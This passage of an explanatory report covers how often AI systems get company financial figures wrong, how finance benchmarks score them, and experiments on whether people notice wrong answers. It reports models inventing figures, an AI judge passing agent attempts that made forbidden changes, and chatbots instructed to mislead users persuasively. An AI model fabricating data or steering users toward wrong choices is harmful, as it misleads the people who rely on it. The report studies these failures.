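But the venture had borrowed much of the money. The table listed an 18.1% stake in the centre with a $7.2 million share of the mortgage, which implies a total mortgage of about $40 million. That leaves about $22 million for the owners to pay, and 90% of that is close to the true answer of $20.2 million. Of the three models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro used this calculation. A reader who checked the other two models' multiplication would have found no mistake.

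Anyone who sees the intermediate figures can spot some calculation errors. In the Spanish study, chatbots were prompted to calculate averages of two measures, and they sometimes gave an average that was not between them. One chatbot gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct score was 0.56.

Errors also carry forward. When Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk asked for a correction, a chatbot might state the right return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' money) and then keep using the wrong one. A system that starts with Northfield's unrestated revenue of 1,212,500 will produce wrong results that agree with one another. It will calculate growth of 5.9%, put last year's margin at 6.9% instead of 7.0%, and conclude that operating income grew two and a half times as fast as revenue, when the true multiple is about two.

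It is hard to tell what such errors cost an investor. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk calculated the returns from buying each chatbot's top five shares every month and betting against its bottom five. With the plain question, these portfolios beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month, which could easily be chance. The detailed prompt raised this to 2.24%, and human correction raised it to 3.04%. But correction did not make the chatbots better at predicting which of the 35 companies would beat the index. They were right 57.9% of the time before correction and 57.1% after it. The test also covered only ten months in one market, so the extra return is weak evidence that the corrections helped.

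### Unsupported causes and comparisons

The last step, wording the reply, can introduce an error even when every number is right. "Revenue grew by 7.3%, driven by the Professional division" reads like a normal sentence from a results article, but Northfield's table has no fiscal 2025 revenue for either division, so it can't show which one grew faster. Netflix's buybacks, described earlier, were a real case of a correct percentage with a false explanation. A reply can also drop a condition that the company attached to a figure.

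Comparative questions seem to encourage unsupported claims. When Jiang and colleagues moved from asking 17 models about a single passage to asking them to compare companies, the number of unsupported comparisons rose by 4,834. For questions about one company over several years, more than a third of the errors came from misunderstanding the question. Models often listed what happened each year when asked for a trend. Users can easily notice this mistake, but an invented trend is harder to spot because it looks like the answer they wanted.

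### Numbers with no source

When the data lacks a figure, the LLM sometimes makes up one that fits the sentence. One of the Spanish study's chatbots used a closing share price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the data. Another turned a description of a company as "overvalued" into a price-earnings ratio of 22. A third gave every bank the same score of 0.85 instead of assessing each one.

An invented figure can pass a check that the numbers add up. Suppose a user asks how fast Northfield's Consumer division grew, and the system fills the blank cell for fiscal 2025 with 441,000. The division then appears to have grown by 7.1%. Subtracting 441,000 from the restated total leaves 756,300 for Professional, which would mean growth of 7.4%. Both rates are close to the company's 7.3%, and the two divisions must add up to the total because the Professional figure was calculated by subtraction.

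FailSafeQA shows that some models readily invent information when the whole report is missing or irrelevant. o3-mini, the model that had coped best with flawed questions, did so in 41% of these cases, and it did worse with no report than with the wrong one. It responded properly to only 27% of requests for a piece of writing, such as a blog post, compared with 63% of ordinary questions. The models Kamble and colleagues tested are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products. But an upload can still easily fail, and the user may not notice.

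Training a model on financial text can make it invent figures more often. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared three versions of a small model, Mistral 7B, on summaries of 240 financial texts, 80 of which came from real annual reports. The original version invented a sum of money in 5.4% of its summaries. After extra training on financial language, the rate was 82.5%. Further training on financial questions and arithmetic raised it to 90.8%.

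The trained versions had picked up stock phrases, repeating amounts such as "USD 3.3 billion" and an operating cash flow of "USD 1011 million" in summaries of unrelated texts. The most frequent of these appeared in between a third and a half of the summaries. The models had apparently learned that a financial summary contains such amounts, but not that the amounts must come from the text. When the text contained no sums of money, the trained versions invented some at least 90% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the original model.

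This was one small model with a few thousand training examples, so larger products may behave differently. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern, though. In their study, finance-trained models invented more than the other groups but made fewer numerical slips than general open models. But the model that best resisted inventing answers in FailSafeQA, Palmyra-Fin, was also built for finance. It comes from Writer, the company that employs the test's designers. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "trained for finance" whether a model is more or less likely to invent answers.

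### Why a wrong answer reads as well as a right one

An LLM picks words that fit the text so far, and "Northfield's revenue grew by 5.9%" reads as well as "Northfield's revenue grew by 7.3%". Unlike a spelling mistake, a wrong digit in a company's accounts usually doesn't break a pattern that is common in the model's training data. The error may also occur before the model writes anything. If retrieval supplies last year's report, the model will describe those figures as fluently as it would this year's.

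People often slow down or hedge when they are unsure of a number, and listeners learn to notice. An LLM's phrasing is a much poorer guide to whether its numbers are reliable. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call this a "fluency trap", in which the explanation is coherent even when the numbers are wrong, so mistakes go unnoticed. Lee (2026), in *Reliability in Financial QA*, a seminar talk at Seoul National University, adds that a question-answering system shows its user mainly the result, which hides errors in earlier steps.

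Seeing more of the working does not always help. In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2023, last revised October 2025), Li, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 7,114 earnings releases from 1,000 US-listed companies, along with the main financial statements. For each release, the model had to pick the three most informative sentences, calculate three useful measures and forecast earnings per share a year ahead.

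In spot checks of the output, the reasoning was coherent and the choices were relevant. But the forecasts got the direction of earnings right only 49.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, and 47.7% when the researchers asked for the direction outright. Professional analysts got it right 71.1% of the time. Forecasting is harder than looking up a figure, and GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but the results show that sensible-looking reasoning can be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

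A model's stated confidence is of limited help in judging whether its answer is right. GPT-4 Turbo rated its own confidence at 0.69 out of 1 on average. The rating tended to be higher when the model focused on the same measures as analysts, and those forecasts were more accurate. But it also rose when the model had picked longer sentences, and sentence length was unrelated to accuracy. For releases published after the model's training data ended, the forecasts got worse but the confidence did not systematically fall. The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* was a more extreme case, with confidence close to 100% on factual questions almost regardless of whether it was right.

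## How often the answers are wrong, and how to read the scores

A single answer gives few signs of whether it is right, so the best guide is how often similar systems have answered similar questions correctly. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answers agreed in advance. In late 2026 the best systems earned about two-thirds of the marks on a hard test of the work junior analysts do. The score depends heavily on which questions the testers chose and how strictly they marked the answers, so it doesn't mean that a third of the figures in an ordinary answer are wrong.

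### What Finance Agent asks

The Netflix question discussed earlier came from Finance Agent, a benchmark run by Vals AI. Finance Agent v2 has 927 questions about public companies, all reviewed by experts. Vals AI publishes 27 of them, licenses 450 to customers and keeps the other 450 private. Only the private questions count towards the published scores, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the questions it will face.

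Each model works as an agent with six tools, which now include a calculator and a record of past share prices as well as the search and reading tools described earlier. It has up to two hours per question, though nearly all models average less than half an hour. Each model's score is its average over three runs of the test.

The questions require the depth of analysis a bank would expect from a second- or third-year analyst. Many need figures from several filings or a detail from a footnote. One question is how Home Depot and Lowe's differ in the number of days they hold inventory before selling it. Another is how the big US banks rank by how far their capital exceeds the regulatory minimum.

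*Investing in Vals*, an announcement by a16z, one of Vals AI's investors, says the company limits how often anyone can run the private questions. A developer that licensed the other 450 questions could still tune its model to that style of question, and its score might then improve more than its answers to ordinary users.

### How an answer gets its mark

Each question comes with a list of checks, some of which carry more weight than others. The main score, called partial credit, is the weighted share of checks that an answer passes. A few checks are "dealbreakers", which cover facts or numbers so important that an answer missing any of them scores zero. The stricter all-pass score counts an answer as correct only if it passes every check.

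Suppose the question about Northfield's growth and margin had four checks. Revenue growth of 7.3% and an operating margin of 7.5% are dealbreakers worth four points each. Mentioning the restatement and giving the year-end date are worth one point each. An answer that omits only the restatement scores 90% with partial credit but fails under all-pass scoring. An answer that gives growth of 5.9% earns nothing under either method, even if the rest is correct.

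A partial-credit score of 65% is the average credit per answer, not the share of answers that were right. No answer can earn more than 100%, so at least 65% of the answers must have earned some credit. An answer that fails a dealbreaker earns none, so at most 35% can have failed one.

All-pass scores are lower. In June 2026 no model had scored above 46%. By late October the best score was either 50.9% or 55.8%; Vals AI gives both figures on the same page. Either way, the best model left something out or got something wrong in nearly half of its answers.

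Three LLMs mark the answers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. AI markers can be consistent without being right. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had an LLM judge 2,160 recorded attempts by AI agents at customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed only 56.2% of the time with the benchmark's scoring, which compared the result with the correct one. The judge passed at least ten of the 11 attempts in which the agent made a change that the rules forbade.

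Im's judge had to decide from a transcript, without a correct result for comparison. The markers in Finance Agent have the much easier job of looking for a list of facts, so their marks are probably more reliable than Im's results suggest, though errors or omissions in the list can still make the marks wrong.

### Did Centene owe its customers a rebate?

One question that Vals AI displays is whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay policyholders a rebate in fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2020 and, if not, in which year it came closer to owing one. US rules require health insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan, and to pay a rebate if they spend less.

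The AI answer shown, which scored 100, divides Centene's medical costs by its premium revenue. The ratio is 91.9% for 2025 ($157.7 billion divided by $171.6 billion) and 86.2% for 2020 ($86.3 billion divided by $100.1 billion). Both are above the higher minimum of 85%, so the answer is "No" for the company as a whole. The closer year was 2020, at 1.2 percentage points above that minimum.

However, the rules apply to particular plans in particular states. According to a note in the same answer, Centene had set aside $294 million for such rebates at the end of 2025 and $238 million at the end of 2020. A policyholder who asked whether Centene had to pay a rebate could reasonably expect the answer "Yes, on some plans, in both years". That is arguably the better reading of the question. Vals AI wants every question to have one answer and no competing interpretations, and this question doesn't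 meet that standard.

The ratio also depends on which revenue figure the model uses. If it had divided by premium and service revenue together, another total in Centene's accounts, the 2020 ratio would have been 83.1%. Because that is below the 85% minimum, a reader would have concluded that Centene as a whole probably did owe rebates. The displayed answer includes the reason premium revenue is the right choice, but a shorter answer might have given 83.1% without identifying the revenue figure used.

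If any of the 450 scored questions can be read in more than one way, a model could lose marks even though all its figures are correct. A model can also earn full marks for an answer that would mislead the person relying on it.

### Which tasks go well

Scores vary far more between kinds of task than between the leading models. These are the best scores in each of the nine categories of v2 in late October 2026:

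| Kind of task | What the questions ask for | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Results compared with forecasts and guidance | 84.8% |
| General qualitative | Summaries and comparisons of what companies disclose | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | Reported figures, growth rates and ratios | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | Share-price movements and returns | 79.7% |
| Disclosure analysis | Changes in wording, definitions and divisions over several years | 74.5% |
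| Adjustments | The steps between reported and adjusted figures | 60.5% |
| Comparables | Valuations of similar companies, side by side | 52.0% |
| Precedents | The prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Valuations and forecasts built from many inputs | 34.5% |

These nine top scores come from five different models, so no single product achieves them all. Scores in the hardest categories have risen quickly. In June no model had scored more than 23% on precedents or financial modelling, while scores in the simpler retrieval and summary categories were already above 70%.

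The questions about Northfield would mostly fall under general quantitative analysis. Explaining the 25,500 gap between its reported and adjusted operating income would count as an adjustment, but the real questions in that category are harder than reading one reconciliation table. One, for example, requires the model to compare Honeywell's reconciliations over several years and find the new items.

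Financial modelling, which analysts usually do in a spreadsheet, includes discounted cash flow valuations. These estimate what a company is worth today from forecasts of the cash it will produce. Vals AI describes how two models handled the same valuation. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, collected market data and two filings, extracted the inputs and ran its calculations in batches. It finished in 12 steps and passed most of the checks.

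GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, needed 34 steps and failed most of them. Its numbers were close to the expected ones but outside the permitted margin. They might have been good enough for an investor who wanted a rough idea of the company's value, so a low modelling score doesn't always mean the result is useless. Small errors are much harder to excuse in a reported figure such as revenue.

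### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Headline scores have risen a good deal since 2023, but they come from several different tests. On FinanceBench, a 2023 set of questions about company filings, GPT-4 Turbo with a retrieval system gave a wrong answer or no answer 81% of the time. The combined figure is hard to interpret because a user can see a refusal but may not notice a wrong answer.

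Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues (2025), in *Finance Agent Benchmark*, introduced the first version of Finance Agent. OpenAI's o3 came top with 48.3%, at an average cost of $3.69 per answer, according to The Decoder. A year later the best score in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, which had 537 questions, was 64.4%. Later versions produced these results:

| Version | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
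| v1 | 2025 | 48.3% |
| v1.1 | May 2026 | 64.4% |
| v2 | June 2026 | 57.9% |
| v2 | October 2026 | 65.4% |
| v2.1 | November 2026 | 69.5% |

Scores appeared to fall between May and June because the test became harder. For v2, Vals AI dropped the categories built around simple retrieval, allowed less rounding and added questions that connect several documents. It also began to expect insights that a skilled analyst would include without being asked.

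The benchmark's latest update, from v2 to v2.1, seems to have pushed scores up. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* shows Claude Fable 5.2 in first place on v2.1 with 69.5%, four points above the top score on v2. But many models that appear in both tables also scored higher on v2.1. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 58.6% to 67.9%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 from 54.1% to 65.4%. Gemini 4 Argon, the leader on v2, gained 2.3 points, more than half of the rise in the top score.

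Progress is easier to judge within one version, because the questions stay the same. On v2, the best score rose from 57.9% to 65.4% in about four months.

Small differences between scores in the same table don't mean much. With 450 questions, a score of around 65% could move by about four points in either direction depending on which questions the test includes. The top nine models on v2.1 are within three points of each other. Price is a poor guide to their order, since Inkling 2 Small scored 67.5% at 18 cents per question and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9% at $8.91.

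### Saturn's test of personal finance

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 models on 121 questions about British personal finance, covering subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. Its much-reported result, from September 2026, was that AI chatbots got the questions wrong 57% of the time. Randall (2026) describes the method and main results in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*.

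Saturn put each question to each model five times, because the same model can answer well once and badly the next. Across all models except one that had since been retired, 43% of the answers passed. On the hard questions, which combined several tax rules and required precise figures, only 12% did. The best model, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, passed 61% of the time overall and 33% on hard questions.

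Only 54% of answers to the easiest questions passed, although these questions covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. Strict marking probably explains much of this. Saturn used all-pass scoring, so an answer had to include every figure, rule, warning and deadline on the marking list for that question. An answer that correctly gave Northfield's revenue growth as 7.3% could fail for not mentioning the restatement.

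More than half of the failures were omissions: 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and out-of-date guidance for 2.3% of failures. "Wrong 57% of the time" is therefore a misleading summary, because many of the failed answers may have contained no false statement. But leaving out a deadline can do as much damage as stating something false.

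Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, which benefit if people think chatbots are no substitute for an adviser. Readers must give Saturn their name, email address and employer to get the report. None of this makes the figures false, but Saturn decided what a complete answer had to contain, and a longer list of requirements would produce more failures.

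For someone reading company accounts, the overall failure rate matters less than the difference between paid and free models. Paid models failed 49% of the time and free ones 63% on the same questions, marked the same way. An investor who reads about the best model's score but uses a free chatbot should expect worse results.

### From one score to a page of figures

People rarely ask for only one number. A short note on a company might contain 20 figures, all of which need to be right. If each figure is 98% likely to be correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one such note in three will contain at least one wrong figure.

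| Chance that each figure is right | All 5 right | All 20 right | All 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

The same arithmetic may help explain the low scores for financial modelling. If a valuation depends on 20 inputs and calculations, and a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it would get them all right only 36% of the time, so the final number would usually be wrong.

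Errors in real answers are not independent, however. If a system opens Northfield's fiscal 2025 report by mistake, every figure it takes as the latest will be a year old. In the extreme case, a note's 20 figures are either all right or all wrong, so a system that gets 98% of figures right would produce a perfect note 98% of the time. The real share of perfect notes is probably between that and the 67% expected if errors were independent. Both cases average 0.4 wrong figures per note, but in the extreme case all the errors fall in the 2% of notes where every figure is wrong.

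Errors clustered this way in Kim and Huang's test of database look-ups, described earlier. Most of the best agent's errors came from confusing fiscal years, so a user would have seen few when researching a company with a December year end, but might have seen several in one table for a company with a March year end.

Longer reports have more room for errors. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a vendor's guide to such tests, describes a study that checked the claims in AI-written research reports. The share that were factual ranged from 86.0% for OpenAI's system to 53.2% for Grok. At 86%, a report with 50 claims would contain seven that fail the check. Gemini wrote the highest-rated agent report, but only 69.6% of its claims were factual, so even a report that readers like may need substantial correction.

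### Simple questions and rare disasters

Finance Agent probably makes AI systems look worse at simple look-ups than they are. Someone who asks for Northfield's total revenue needs one number from one page, but the test is weighted towards questions that need several filings or a buried footnote. According to a16z, the test's designer, Vals AI, also retires tests once models score almost perfectly on them, because they no longer show which model is better. The best models will therefore always fail the current version often, however much they have improved at easier work.

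In other ways, the scores may overstate how accurate the products people use are. The test's questions come from experts who know which terms to use, while an ordinary user may ask about "last year's profit" and leave the system to guess the year and the measure. Gemini 4 Argon spent an average of 16 minutes and $4.38 on each v2 question, far more than a free chatbot is likely to spend on a quick reply. Models may also have seen older filings, or articles about them, during training, which can't help them with newly released results.

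A capable system with the right filing can reasonably be expected to usually get a plainly labelled figure right, and to be much less reliable when it has to adjust, compare or forecast. No test gives a precise error rate for every kind of question. The most useful check on a published score is whether the test's questions resemble the reader's own.

Even when a test's questions are very similar to the reader's own, its score gives little indication of how serious the errors are. *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), 金融界's Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, describes two failed answers from Saturn's test. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension tax rule wrongly, which could have cost someone who followed its advice £17,500. In the other, a model invented a rule that borrowers who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. All-pass scoring counts each of these answers the same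 as one that left out a minor warning.

Company figures have the same problem. Suppose a system answers 100 questions about Northfield and gets two wrong. If it gives revenue growth as 7.2% instead of 7.3%, the mistake will harm hardly anyone. If it swaps the two columns and reports that revenue fell by 6.8%, an investor might sell the shares. The system's accuracy is 98% whether both mistakes are of the first kind or the second. The Roadzen article would have scored quite well on a count of correct figures because it had the company's revenue and growth right, but its figure for what analysts expected was nearly double the correct one.

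## Whether people notice wrong answers: experiments and evidence from work

A wrong figure for Northfield's revenue does no damage if the investor who asked for it spots the mistake. To find out how often people do, researchers have deliberately given them bad answers and recorded how they responded. The experiments used logic puzzles, fund choices, pension portfolios and a share-price forecast. None asked people to check a figure against a company's accounts, so the percentages don't estimate how often an analyst or a journalist would miss a wrong figure. The experiments are more useful for showing what makes a wrong answer easier or harder to reject.

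### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of Shaw and Nave's three studies, 359 people were given puzzles in a university laboratory. A third worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, on the same screen. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

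People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could use the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, but when they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because some participants would have thought of the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. It is a fall of 14.3 points across all puzzles, or about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted the chatbot, if it affected only those.

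Access to the chatbot also raised people's self-rated confidence, which averaged 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. An investor who feels surer of Northfield's margin after asking a chatbot therefore has little reason to treat that feeling as evidence that the figure is right.

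In the second study, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When the chatbot was available, the time limit reduced the share of correct answers from 51.9% to 38.9%. It did not make people who consulted the chatbot more likely to accept a wrong answer. They accepted wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

In the third study, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so the study can't show which of them helped.

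Each person in the third study also did one puzzle without the chatbot. The group with payment and feedback solved 64.2% of these, compared with 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, a gap of about 19 points. In the other group the gap was about 12 points (42.4% and 30.7%). Payment and feedback improved people's results overall, but there is no sign that they reduced how much wrong chatbot answers hurt performance. These gaps are rough because they rest on a single puzzle per person.

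In each of the first two studies, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot. People with higher scores on a short intelligence test accepted fewer wrong answers in the first study, but in the second the scores did not predict who followed the chatbot.

### What changes when people see the right answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied feedback when participants were not paid for correct answers. In each of four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser before answering again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make things up. Participants were told that the adviser might be wrong and that they should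 think critically.

The third experiment, with 420 psychology students, was the hardest test for the assistant. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth it always argued against an answer that the student had got right and was, on average, 95% sure of. Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. About half of them had no conversation at all and saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer. These are the shares who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question:

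| | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, getting four wrong answers in a row did not make the students less likely to accept a fifth. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, only 21% accepted the wrong answer from an assistant that had always been wrong.

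Feedback also had a drawback, because students who had seen the assistant proved right four times were the most likely to accept its fifth answer, which was wrong. An investor who checks four of Northfield's figures and finds them correct could similarly accept a fifth that is an adjusted margin labelled as a reported one.

The students noticed bad advice to some extent. At the end of the second experiment, which gave no feedback, they rated how often the adviser had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The assistant that was always right averaged 3.0 and the one that was always wrong averaged 4.0. But any suspicions they had during the conversations did not make them harder to persuade. On the last question, which they were unsure about, the assistant that was always right persuaded 90% of them and the one that was always wrong persuaded 89%.

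Knowing something about the subject seems to help people notice wrong answers. In the first two experiments, the first conversation was about a question the student had felt sure of. When the assistant disagreed with them, students switched to its answer 84% of the time if it was correct and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On the final questions, where students had little idea of the answer, whether the assistant was correct made no detectable difference to how often they accepted its answer.

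In the third experiment, arguments persuaded more students than bare answers did. Conversations persuaded 42% of students, and one-line hints persuaded 17%. In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the LLM advisers with other participants. When arguing for a false answer on the last question, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time and the human advisers 33%. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

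These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes, because Jones and colleagues told the LLM to be as persuasive as it could. A chatbot that has swapped Northfield's two columns has no instruction to defend the result and may withdraw it as soon as the user objects. But a user who has never seen the accounts has no reason to object.

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial advice often comes late and that many other things affect the outcome. If Northfield's shares fall in the spring, the investor can't tell from the fall that the margin in January's answer was wrong. But anyone who opens the filing can find the correct figure at once.

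### Choosing between two funds

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed an investment decision in which one choice was better whatever the market did. Participants first decided how much of 100 units of play money to invest in each of six rounds. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same made-up share index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

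For someone who invests 45 units a round, Fund A leaves (45 − 2) × 0.91, or 39.1 units, and Fund B leaves (45 − 6) × 0.97, or 37.8. Index growth multiplies both amounts equally, so Fund A always ends up ahead. For someone who invests all 100 units, the amounts are 89.2 and 91.2, so Fund B does. Fund B becomes the better choice above about 67 units.

Among participants who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better of two funds. Participants in the other groups had to consult an adviser, whose task was to promote one of the funds, picked at random. Most consulted either another participant or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, and a smaller group talked to people who said they worked as financial advisers. The table shows how many chose the better fund in each group.

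| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot reduced correct choices by 29.3 percentage points when it promoted the worse fund. Yet when Greubel and colleagues asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. A high score on a test of financial questions would therefore have been little evidence that this chatbot's advice was safe to follow.

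Disclosing a conflict of interest did not help either. People who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. They followed the chatbot's advice about as often as people who had no such warning.

Being right to begin with did not protect people either. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the other one. Some may have picked the lower percentage fee, which happened to be the correct choice at that level of investment, and people who have the right answer for no particular reason are easier to persuade to change it.

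The main reason to be careful with these numbers is that the stakes were very low. Given the fees and odds that Greubel and colleagues set, someone who invested everything lost about six pence on average by choosing the worse fund, and nobody could expect to lose more than about nine. Two short multiplications would have shown which fund was better, but few people would do them to save six pence. Someone moving a real pension has much more reason to check, and much more to lose if they don't, because a small difference in annual fees compounds over decades.

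### Following advice without over-relying on it

Following AI advice can be sensible, so to show over-reliance, a study needs a correct answer to compare with people's choices and evidence of what they would have chosen without the advice. Greubel and colleagues had both. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a decision with no single correct answer, so its results can show how much AI influenced people but not whether they relied on it too much.

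In one experiment, 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 each divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the portfolio. All of them choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. The recommendation came from either GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. Both were based on the same product information, but GPT-4 Turbo's was riskier. Participants knew that an AI had made the recommendation but not which model.

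About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation put 60% of the money into risky products and the other put 20%, people who saw the first would end up with about 15 percentage points more in risky products than people who saw the second. This is a large effect for something as arbitrary as which of two models produced the advice.

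About 81% of people changed their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, but on average only about halfway. A short written rationale made no detectable difference, although in the student experiments a conversation had been far more persuasive than a hint alone. This may be because the rationale was a fixed paragraph that couldn't be adapted to people's doubts.

People whose first portfolio was less efficient than the recommendation made bigger changes than others, but did not end up significantly closer to it. This suggests that people did not follow the advice most closely where they most needed it. Choi and colleagues did not assign people to good or bad starting portfolios, so this is only a correlation.

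In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults personal finance recommendations written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The facts, numbers and recommendation were the same in each style. People liked the planner's style best, even without a label showing who wrote it.

That matters because an LLM can easily write like a planner. But the effect was modest. Style, label and type of decision together explained between 9.8% and 14.8% of the variation in how people rated the advice, how far they trusted it and whether they would feel comfortable following it. Kapadia and colleagues asked about intentions rather than observing behaviour. Because the quality of the advice never changed, their results also can't show whether anyone trusted it too much.

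Accepting a wrong answer is not always unreasonable, even when there is a correct one to compare it against. The people in Shaw and Nave's first study did not know that half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. If ChatGPT had usually solved such puzzles for them before, it made sense to expect the same again. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues gives stronger evidence of over-reliance. Students who had just seen the assistant proved wrong on all four earlier questions still adopted its answer to a fifth 61% of the time. Only 37 students were in that group, and they were unsure of the fifth answer themselves, but it is hard to think of a sensible reason to prefer that assistant's judgment to a coin toss.

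### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

There is little evidence that professional experience makes people harder to mislead. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Each looked at a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and forecast what it would be a month later. Some then discussed the question in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT and were not allowed to talk to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

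*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the executives who used ChatGPT raised their price forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revised forecasts proved more accurate. The ChatGPT users were also more likely than before to forecast a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

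The result about accuracy is weak because everyone forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month. If the price had risen sharply, the people who raised their forecasts would have looked more accurate. Adding more executives would not fix this. The experiment is better evidence that ChatGPT made people's forecasts more optimistic and more precise, which is a problem because the version they used had no current market data. The experiment also had no group who reconsidered their forecasts on their own, so some of the change may have come from having a second try.

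### Analysts with AI in their data platform

Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied analysts' actual work. In December 2023 the data company FactSet launched Mercury, an AI assistant that answers questions from FactSet's databases and produces charts, and gave it to existing subscribers at no extra cost. Using brokers' research reports on American companies from January 2022 to October 2024, the researchers compared how reports that cited FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period. Their sample has 46,853 observations, each pairing a report with a company it covers, from 413 teams of analysts.

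After the launch, the reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis than the others. They were also more likely to come out within three days of a company's results.

The earnings forecasts in them became less accurate. Xue and colleagues compared each forecast with other analysts' recent forecasts for the same company, and on this scale accuracy fell by 0.157 standard deviations. The average forecast in the sample had been more accurate than the typical recent one by 0.435, so after a fall of this size it would still be more accurate. An earlier draft of the study reported a 59% rise in errors, but that figure is not in the abstract of the September 2026 version.

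The loss of accuracy occurred mainly among busy analysts, those who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. It was small or absent for analysts with lighter workloads. Xue and colleagues conclude that AI makes information easier to find but leaves people with more to verify and weigh up, and that busy analysts don't have enough attention to do this.

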